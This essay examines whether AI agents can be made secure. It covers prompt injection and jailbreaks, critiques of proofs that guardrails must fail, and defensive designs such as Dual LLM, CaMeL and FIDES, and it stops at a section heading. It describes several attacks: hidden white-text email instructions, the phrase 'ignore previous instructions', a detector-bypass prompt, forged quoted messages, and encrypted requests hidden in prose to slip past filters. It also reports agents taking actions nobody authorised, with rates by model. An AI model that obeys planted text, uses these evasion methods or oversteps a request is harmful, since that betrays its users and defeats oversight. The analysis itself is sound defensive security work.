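# Whether deployed AI can be made reliably secure and safe, and what an assistant that does only what it is asked would require

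## What it means for an AI assistant to be secure, safe and reliable

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces causes actions such as sending mail, changing a file or paying a bill. Such assistants now read people's correspondence, book services, write code and spend money. They fail when an outsider turns them against the user, or when they go beyond the user's request with no outsider involved. Security engineers, AI developers and their critics disagree about whether anyone can make these systems reliable enough to use a mailbox or bank account unsupervised. Much of the disagreement draws on ideas about secure software that are older than language models.

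Suppose someone has an assistant with access to their mail and calendar, and on Monday morning they type a single request, "Summarise my inbox."

### From text to action

A language model on its own only produces text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model turns this text into actions. In the inbox case, the software assembles a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools (read mail, send mail, change the calendar) and the user's request. The model continues the text with a line in an agreed format that means "fetch the unread messages". The software recognises the format, gets the messages from the mail server and adds their contents to the block. The model then continues this longer text with either another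 tool call or the finished summary.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its definition of an agent, which takes a high-level goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. The definition also specifies that human oversight is far less frequent than the agent's actions. The user in the example sees one summary, but the agent may have made a dozen tool calls that nobody checked, and a mistake in the third can affect the nine after it. An agent may also email a false statement to a client before the user sees it, whereas a chatbot's false statement has no effect until someone believes it.

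### Orders and reading matter in one stream

The model has a single input, so the text of a stranger's email reaches it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

Older software had a similar problem, which engineers solved. A website that looks up a customer by name inserts the name the visitor typed into a database command written in SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the name separate, so that the database engine never interprets the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions.

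Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around emails, telling the model to treat the marked text as data, and training it to give the developer's and user's words priority over other text. This helps, but the markers are themselves tokens in the model's input and only change the probabilities of what comes next. David C describes such methods as an overlay on a technology that does not make the distinction. A parameterised query makes it impossible for the database to run a name as a command, whereas good training only makes a model unlikely to follow a command in an email.

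Email makes the problem harder because so much of it consists of requests. If a colleague called Anna writes "send me the contract by Friday", a good summary reports her request, so her words have to influence the output. The user may later type "do what Anna asks", and the assistant should then act on the same sentence. A label reading "never obey this" would have been right when the assistant was summarizing the email, but wrong once the user gave that instruction.

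Prompt injection is text, planted in material an agent reads or typed to it directly, that makes the agent act against the wishes of the person it serves. The programmer Simon Willison and others coined the term independently in the summer of 2022, according to an account in The Economist reproduced in Willison's *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025). David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them. For example, a stranger who cannot open a user's mailbox could email instructions to an assistant that can.

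### "And nothing else"

A definition of secure software that Cowan (2006), in a message to a secure-coding mailing list, credited to Ivan Arce also fits AI assistants well. Software that does its job is reliable, but to be secure it must do its job "and nothing else". Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, similarly requires a trustworthy system to show all the functionality its users expect and none that they don't, and adds that there must be "some compelling basis to believe that to be so".

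A tester can check the first half of Arce's sentence, that the program does what it should, by giving the assistant an inbox and comparing its summary with the emails. The things the program should do make a finite list, and each produces an output the tester can inspect. To confirm the second half, "nothing else," someone would have to rule out every unwanted action on every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of yet.

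Unwanted actions are also hard to see. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) point out that testers learn to look for missing or incorrect output, while security bugs are usually extra behaviour in a program that otherwise does its job. They imagine a media player that plays every file correctly but does so by writing unencrypted copies to the disk, where a software pirate can take them. They draw what the software should do and what it does as two overlapping circles. Ordinary bugs lie in the part of the first circle that the second doesn't cover, while the media player's flaw lies in the second circle, outside the first, so tests that only check whether songs play will not find it.

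The definition is only as good as the intention behind the program, and engineers on the mailing list raised this problem within a day. One of them asked whether a program is secure if it is "supposed" to pass unchecked input to a database with an administrator's rights. Cowan replied that what a program is "supposed to" do is a matter of intent, and that a bumper sticker has no room for the qualifications. Some years later, on another list, Frantz gave a real example in *What do we mean by Secure?* The Windows autorun feature for floppy disks and flash drives did exactly what its makers intended, but was still one of the system's biggest security problems.

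This is tolerable for a media player, because its makers can settle in writing, once for all users, what it is intended to do. What an assistant is intended to do changes with every request, and the user describes it in only a few words of ordinary language, so the first circle is blurred as well. For example, "Summarise my inbox" leaves open whether the assistant may mark the messages as read, open the links in them, or look up a sender on the web.

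### Two ways of failing

Suppose that one of Monday's messages looks like a parcel notice from a courier. Below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction to forward the latest message from the bank to a given address and leave the notice out of the summary. The assistant does both. The user receives a clear and accurate summary of everything else, and has no reason to look further. As in the media player example, there is a side effect, but here a stranger chooses it.

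An assistant asked for a summary can go wrong even without the courier's message. It reads a client's invitation for Thursday at three, finds a dentist's appointment in the calendar at the same hour, cancels the appointment and accepts the invitation. It carries out each step competently and mentions both changes in the summary, but the user asked for neither. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user authorised, taken by the agent with no attacker involved. The scope of a request is what it authorises, meaning the actions, means and affected people it covers, whether the user stated them or both sides could take them as understood. Syed and colleagues give a blunter example, an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

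The two failures can produce the same unwanted email, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. A filter that searches for hostile text will find none in the dentist case, and an assistant that understands its user's habits very well might still mistake the white paragraph for one of the user's wishes. Whether the dentist case is a failure at all also depends on the user, because some would be delighted with the result, whereas no user wants a stranger to have the letter from the bank. Holger Peine, who thought Arce's kind of wording too abstract for the public, proposed "Works even if you try to dupe it" instead. That slogan suits the case of the courier's message but doesn't cover the dentist case.

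People usually call an assistant secure when outsiders cannot turn it against its user, and safe when its actions cause no serious harm, whether or not it is under attack. Removing its ability to send mail and change the calendar would prevent both of Monday's accidents, but the assistant could then do less.

### Average behaviour and behaviour under attack

Capability is what a system can do, while reliability means behaving acceptably every time, even under changing and hostile conditions, rather than succeeding on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability under ordinary conditions, without attacks, into four properties that it treats as separate from accuracy: consistency (repeating a task gives the same result), robustness (the agent still works when a tool fails or a request is rephrased), predictability (the agent's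 stated confidence matches its results) and safety (harm stays limited when something goes wrong).

Suppose two assistants each produce a good summary nine times in ten. One fails on every inbox that contains Portuguese, which is one inbox in ten, and on no other. The other fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by running each task several times, taking its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first assistant therefore scores 1, and the second, with *p* = 0.9 on every inbox, scores 0.8², or 0.64. A user can learn to read the Portuguese mail personally, but can't plan around failures that could happen on any inbox.

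Severity is harder to fit into a single number. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An assistant that sends a bank letter to a stranger once in a hundred tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that misfiles a newsletter four times in a hundred. They keep safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the rest would hide rare catastrophes, but the separate score may hide them too, since it rates these two assistants the same. The chance of a failure also grows with use. An assistant that behaves acceptably on 99 days in 100 has a less than 3 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure, if the days are independent.

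All of this assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure. Schneider notes that attackers, unlike thunderstorms and worn-out components, have motives. If one message in a million would make the assistant forward private mail, the assistant would be very reliable on ordinary correspondence. But an attacker who finds such a message will send only that one, so the average over ordinary mail no longer measures the user's risk. An attacker can also succeed through persistence alone. If each hostile email independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 87 per cent. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, should need fewer attempts, because each failure is a clue to what to try next.

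### Guardrails and how to count their failures

A guardrail is any rule, trained refusal or filter meant to stop a model from producing or doing something forbidden. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance when the owner of the mailbox coaxes the assistant into writing a fraudulent invoice. It is useful to distinguish this from the attack in the courier's message because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the courier's case, even though both attacks work by putting the right text into the same stream.

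The attack success rate is one of two numbers that describe how well a guardrail works. It is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result, and the choice of denominator can change it greatly. If testers make 50 attempts on each of 20 tasks, and 10 attempts succeed, each on a different task, the rate is 1 per cent by attempts and 50 per cent by tasks. The rate also depends on the attacker, so a guardrail with a low rate against a fixed list of old attacks may still have a high one against an adaptive attacker.

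A false positive is a legitimate request or action that a safeguard blocks. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest messages, someone who gets 50 a day will miss one every other day. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the same filter raises about a hundred false alarms for every real attack, even if it catches every attack. Tightening a filter usually lowers the attack success rate but raises the number of false positives, so neither figure means much without the other. Schneider observes that a system that does nothing gives attackers no way to learn anything. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero, but it cannot summarise the inbox.

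### Four views and three questions

There are four views on whether such an assistant can be made reliable. The first is that no safeguard can stop every attack, so some risk will always remain. The second is that guarantees must come from the software around the model, which can refuse to send a message whatever text the model produces. The third is that training and constant testing will make AI safe enough. Its supporters can point to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, and success rates for prompt injection falling over time. The fourth is that securing AI will itself harm people who attacked nothing. The views overlap. David C, for example, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a full cure, so he wants ordinary code to limit what the model's output can do.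 The views differ on three questions: what "only what it was asked" means when the request is three words long, what tests can show about behaviour that nobody has listed, and which ways of building and running an assistant keep its failures small.

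## The view that no safeguard can stop every attack

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection.

SQL injection is now rare on websites, though fixing it took many years. Security researchers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of leaked databases pushed the makers of web software towards safer defaults. Engineers have treated related flaws in the same way. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a slot in memory can hold, and the machine runs the excess as code. Some ARM processors now tag each piece of memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. These fixes work because running a command and storing a value are different operations inside the machine, so an engineer can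 find where the program confuses them and separate them there. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no point where an engineer could separate the two.

Blocking known attacks doesn't solve this problem. A recruiter's assistant that scores CVs may receive one containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The developer can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase it. The post therefore treats prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every precaution, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate this risk.

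This is an engineer's judgement about current models, and David C presents it as one. Someone might still build a model with separate channels for instructions and data. Other researchers have tried to prove that some gap in the safeguards will always remain.

### A theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers the most general of these proofs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), published in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a system of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs a machine could check, then it leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

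The proof begins with a checker, a program C(*T*, *p*) that takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p* and returns 1 only when *T* is true and *p* proves it. For instance, *T* might be "this prompt breaks the policy", and the checker would return 1 if *p* proved that it does. Vassilev counts every kind of guardrail as a checker, from cleaning training data to requiring approval for an agent's actions.

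The proof also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts. Putting a harmless request about the weather, followed by "Ignore this.", in front of any forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. A finite set would have a longest member, so the set must be infinite.

Vassilev then picks the statement that every program that prints a forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. A short program can print a million copies of the letter *a*, but a million random letters usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string, so the statement is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts.

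To show that no checker can confirm this, Vassilev describes a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, short ones first, and prints the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. If the program's text takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, which takes about 20 bits to write down, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever stopped, this program would have printed *x* after the checker accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can print it. The checker accepts only truths, so the program must run forever. The checker therefore can't confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

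Up to this point the argument is Chaitin's, and it holds. Vassilev then concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will get the system to output what the policy forbids. NIST announced the result in a June 2026 news release, saying that there will always be ways to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim for security professionals. Nobody seems to have published a criticism of the proof since then, but its last step has several problems.

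The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. For example, if a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by a million random letters, the shortest program that prints the whole prompt is almost certainly longer than a million bits. The checker above could never prove this, but a crude filter that looks for the word "bomb" would still block the prompt.

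The proof's definitions are also a problem. Vassilev defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so every *x* in the proof is a prompt that does not get through. If the set instead includes all the prompts that the policy ought to block, the search program needs a way to tell them from other strings of the same length, and that would already be a perfect filter, though perhaps a very slow one.

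A cautious guardrail could block every prompt that it cannot prove harmless. Because some truths are unprovable, it would block some harmless prompts, but attackers could not use those truths to get a harmful prompt through.

Vassilev's theorem does not imply the wider claim that some harmful prompt always gets through. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It is a finite set of one rule, and the theorem holds for it because no checker attached to it could confirm the statements about program length, yet it blocks every harmful prompt.

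Vassilev could fairly reply that such a system is not aligned in the paper's sense, which requires it to process acceptable prompts as well as block the others. But the proof never uses this requirement, and adding it doesn't make the conclusion follow. Suppose a help desk's policy accepts only 500 fixed questions, each with an answer that a person has read. A simple lookup then processes every acceptable prompt and blocks all the rest, as Vassilev requires. If an open-ended assistant is harder to guard than this help desk, it must be because the assistant is open-ended, and the proof doesn't use that fact.

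Vassilev's second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The logical obstacle disappears for these models, because a table of every possible prompt and its correct verdict would be a perfect filter, but the table would be impossibly large. For a model that reads a million tokens and has a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of full-length prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Nobody could test them all, as Vassilev says, but a rule can deal with many prompts that nobody has tested. For example, a filter that strips out links handles every message that contains one.

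I think the more persuasive part of the paper is an informal argument about language.

The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words alone do not show which. Attackers exploit this ambiguity by writing a request as a poem, setting it in a story, or leading up to it over a long conversation. A filter that has only the words to go on will therefore get some cases wrong. This argument does not rely on Gödel. Vassilev adds that the proof does not give attackers a method for finding attacks, and advises defenders to make new attacks require more resources to find than attackers have.

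Rice's theorem (1953), which often comes up in the same debates, rules out a single procedure that can take any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. To see why, suppose a program never touches the user's mailbox, and someone adds a last line that forwards the mailbox to a stranger. The new program forwards the mailbox only if the old one finishes, so a perfect test for forwarding would also determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that very general AI cannot be certified, but also sets out the theorem's limits. It covers what programs do, not how they look, so a procedure can still check that a program's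 description has at most 100 states. It concerns all programs at once, so a proof about one particular program remains possible, and for one fixed, finite system the question is decidable, though the computation may be hopelessly long. Engineers can also choose programs that are easy to check. For example, if an assistant has no tool that can send anything out, they can tell that it will not forward the mailbox without solving Turing's problem. In an online discussion, *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, two participants agreed that no checker can handle arbitrary specifications with high confidence, but that people can probably, with great difficulty, design systems that a program can check.

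### Hiding a prompt from a weaker filter

Developers often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model to read each prompt first. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof requires the filter to accept, with high probability, prompts drawn from a source of innocent ones, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. It also requires the filter to run significantly faster than the model. Developers usually want a faster filter anyway, since one as powerful as the model would cost as much to run and would itself need aligning.

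The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until the solver has done a set amount of computing. In a version from 1996, the solver receives a number *r* and a large number *n*, and squares *r* *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Extra computers should not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker of the puzzle can skip the work, because *n* is the product of two primes that only the maker knows. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, and the maker picks *t* so that the model has time to finish but the filter does not.

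The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a forbidden request. The result looks like a random string, which would stand out in a prompt, so the attacker hides it in ordinary prose written with a language model. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. If "sunny" and "mild" are equally likely at some point in a message about the weather, the next bit of the encrypted request determines which is used, and later bits determine later words. The bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the message looks like ordinary small talk. The model that receives it recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. To pick out such messages without doing the same work, a filter would have to break the puzzle.

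A filter might instead reword each prompt to try to scramble anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues connect this to watermarking, which places a hidden mark in generated text. They show that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, an attacker can hide a request that survives it too.

They also prove a result about filters that read the model's answers, which holds even for filters with more computing time than the model. The result requires harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Some harmful actions by assistants are easy to recognise. For example, ordinary software can tell whether an assistant is about to send a letter from the bank to an address that the user has never written to.

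The main theorem proves that a vulnerable model can exist. The proof constructs one that looks for a puzzle in every prompt and obeys what it finds, behaviour that Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They answer that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Gluch takes the result to be a resounding no to the question of whether anyone can align a model from outside without understanding how it works inside. The article extends this to every filter-based system and to future technologies. The theorem does not go that far, since it leaves open whether any model on the market would solve a puzzle hidden in a weather report. A well-trained model might also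 decrypt the request and then refuse it. Ball and colleagues would welcome that, because they conclude that judgement has to be inside the model, so their result supports improving models as much as it counts against relying on filters.

The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of another assumption about what computers cannot do quickly, the exponential time hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) on *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists some of the many hardness results that depended on the hypothesis.

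The filtering theorem isn't one of them. It relies on the separate assumption that repeated squaring is slow, and the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. A proof that P equals NP would be a much greater threat to cryptography, but in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow described that question as still unsolved.

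A joint statement of 5 December 2026 might bear on the theorem more directly. In it, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. If someone found a fast way to factor *n*, a filter could recover the two primes and take the puzzle-maker's shortcut. But the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and time-lock puzzles need not depend on factoring. Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, build them from lattice problems, which may resist even quantum computers. Ball and colleagues discuss proving their theorem from other puzzles, and one of their constructions needs no unproved assumption, though it hides only a single request and requires the model and the attacker to share a secret key.

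### A claim the assistant cannot check

An attacker may not need to hide anything. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data, as a database does, would still have to judge whether the statement was true. A defence that made the assistant ignore everything in incoming email would also make it ignore real approvals.

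Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For instance, a patient's test results may go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Five parameters describe each flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also apply them to an agent's actions.

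Suppose the user runs a finance office and has told the assistant to pay any travel refund that a department head has approved. An email arrives in the name of a colleague, Marek, who wants €340 for a train ticket and writes that the department head has approved it.

| Parameter | What it covers | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | Marek, or someone using Marek's name |
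| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The owner of the bank account in the email |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The department that will bear the cost |
| Information type | What action or transfer the request involves | A payment of €340 |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the action | The department head's approval |

The assistant can read the amount and perhaps compare the account number with the staff records, but its only evidence of the approval is the email itself. It could see exactly the same things on two mornings, one when the department head really did approve the trip and one when a fraudster wrote the email. Whatever policy the assistant follows, and however intelligent the model is, it must pay with the same probability *p* on both mornings. Its chance of paying the fraudster is *p* and its chance of refusing the honest colleague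 is 1 − *p*, so the two add up to 1, and at least one of them is a half or more.

The sum covers only error rates, though, and one kind of error may do much more harm than the other. If 98 of every 100 such emails are honest, an assistant that pays them all loses €680 to fraud, while one that refuses them all leaves 98 colleagues out of pocket. If "refusing" only means asking the department head and paying the next day, it does little harm, but it would be more disruptive if the assistant had to ask about everything it read.

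Checking a claim also removes the problem for that claim, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Their theorem applies only while the two mornings look the same, and they do not prove that every deployment contains such a pair. If department heads enter approvals in a system that only they can write to, the assistant can check there, much as offices have long insisted on signed forms. Some true claims still fail, because an approval the head gave in the corridor no longer counts, but Marek can ask the head to enter it.

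Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new circumstances, while each check covers only some of them. Once approvals are on record, the next email may claim that Marek's bank details have changed. An attacker can also appeal to the assistant's sense of what is right. In their example, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. Confirming the meeting helps the user if this is true, but an attacker could send the same email. An office that only wants refunds paid can ignore all such pleas. The argument is much stronger for an assistant that deals with whatever turns up in someone's inbox, because it has no finite list of claims to check.

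Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how easily agents acted on false claims of approval in the first half of 2026. They had one model write emails to an assistant whose user had authorised it only to read. The attacking model revised its email after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three independent runs. In 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios the assistant eventually sent a message without permission, compared with 0.67 per cent for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. Filters trained to spot injections did about as well as chance on such emails. This is strong evidence that the agents were easy to deceive, but weaker evidence that the problem is insoluble, because software with access to the mailbox could check whether the quoted message was in the user's sent mail.

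Another of their tests involved no deception. A colleague's email combined a request the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, with one they had not, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65 per cent of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. So at least some of these errors occur because users don't state their limits, which is easier to fix than a claim that nobody can check.

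### Imperfect by how much

Together, these arguments support a narrower claim than the one NIST publicised. If an assistant takes open-ended text from strangers, acts on some of it and cannot check everything it reads, then no filter will stop every attack while letting every legitimate request through. The refund email is the simplest example. Ball and colleagues add that a fast filter can fail even when a harmful prompt differs detectably from an innocent one, because detecting the difference takes more computing power than the filter has. A developer can avoid this problem by giving up some usefulness, as the help desk with 500 questions does.

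None of the proofs shows how often a well-defended assistant will fail. A filter that misses half of all attacks and one that misses one in ten million are both imperfect, but a bank would treat them very differently. The proofs also don't show how much damage a failure must do. If the payment software needs a person's approval to release more than €500 a day, a fraudster who has completely fooled the assistant can still take at most €500 a day through it without that approval.

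## The view that guarantees must come from the software around the model

Simon Willison has argued since 2022 that defences against prompt injection need guarantees, like the €500 limit on payments, that a language model's judgement cannot provide.

Many early proposals for stopping prompt injection added more AI, such as a second model to screen incoming text or check the first model's output. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, objected that an attacker can write instructions for the screening model as easily as for the main one. One attack quoted there tells the main model to say "LOL" and then asks the injection detector to report that no injection took place. Willison argued that even a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent, and nobody understands language models well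 enough to know whether another layer of AI would stop the rest.

Willison accepted that a defence that works 95 per cent of the time may be good enough for some applications. But a filter's record against past attacks doesn't guarantee that it will stop the next one, whereas a program with no function for sending mail will not send any. Engineers who take this view assume that an attacker can make the model produce any text, and they work on controlling what the surrounding code does with it.

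### A planner that never reads the mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model has the tools but reads only trusted text, mainly what the user types. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, stores the quarantined model's output and passes the privileged model only a name that refers to it.

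When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the messages. The controller stores them as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the messages to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows it to the user when the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2.

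Suppose the inbox contains the courier's notice with the white text. The instruction to forward the bank's letter now reaches only a model that cannot send mail. The instruction to leave the notice out of the summary still works, because the quarantined model writes the summary. An attacker could also use the summary to ask the user to paste a block of scrambled private data into a website, a trick Willison describes in the same post.

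Willison called this design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model also undoes the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that an attacker can still change the values the plan uses, even without being able to change the plan itself.

### Sending Bob the document

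Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind described their system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

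In the two-model design, the privileged model plans to fetch the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, and then fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes adds a line giving a new address for Bob. This line never reaches the privileged model, but the document still goes to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python before any model reads the notes. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy.

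| Step in the program | What the tags record | What a planted line in the notes can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the notes of the last meeting | The notes may contain text from outsiders | Nothing yet |
| Have the quarantined model extract the document's name | The name comes from the notes | The name |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | The address comes from the notes | The address |
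| Fetch the document with that name | The people who may read this document | Which document the program fetches |
| Check the policy, then send the document to the address | The origins of both the document and the address | The values that the policy examines, but not the policy |

A planted instruction to "also forward the letter from the bank" has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. But a planted address does reach the last step. If the policy allows mail only to addresses the user already trusts, the software won't send the document there without the user's approval.

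The attacker might change the document's name instead of Bob's address. A policy that checks only the address would let Bob receive the wrong file. A policy that also checks who may read the file would block a list of salaries, but not an old draft that Bob has permission to read. The tags record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so the software will interrupt an honest request with the same question unless the address is already among the user's trusted contacts.

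Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, since somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve too many actions start approving everything. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier still called it an important advance in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), and Willison called it the first mitigation they had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

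### Labels, and tasks that depend on what the mail says

CaMeL's program can contain branches, but the planner has to plan them before any mail is read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. The guarantee depends on information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and uses ordinary code to decide where data with each label may go.

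The FIDES system gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combining data also combines the labels. If Anna, Bob and the user may read the meeting notes, but only Anna and the user may read the salary list, then only Anna and the user may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, so is the summary.

Two rules then cover most attacks. The software allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it, and it lets data leave only through channels whose readers are all allowed to see that data. Because anything a language model reads can affect any part of its output, the software has to give the output the most restrictive combination of the labels on the input. Under these rules, an ordinary agent can't take any consequential action after reading even one email from a stranger.

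FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as the two-model design does, but only when showing them to the planner would change the planner's label. The planner can also query an isolated model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user says, "Read my last three emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES stores the emails in a variable, uses the isolated model to check whether they contain a meeting request, and shows the planner only the yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the names, which go into the calendar without passing through the planner.

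An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and make up a meeting, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to forward the bank's letter. Strictly speaking, the answer is still untrusted, so whoever writes the policy has to make an exception for it.

The labels in FIDES track data that the agent copies or combines, but not everything an observer might infer from which tools the agent uses. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because blocking every such inference would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

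Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* how easily an indirect leak can get past CaMeL's tags. A program might start with two switches, A and B, both on. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the program turns A off. If A is still on, it then turns B off. At the end, it emails an outsider if B is on. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would turn B off. CaMeL updates tags only on the branches a program takes, so B still counts as public and the email goes out, which tells the outsider that the balance is high.

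An attacker cannot write CaMeL's program, so the planner would have to produce this pattern itself. But the example shows that the tracking code can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents and proved security theorems about its interpreter. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

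### What the checks cost

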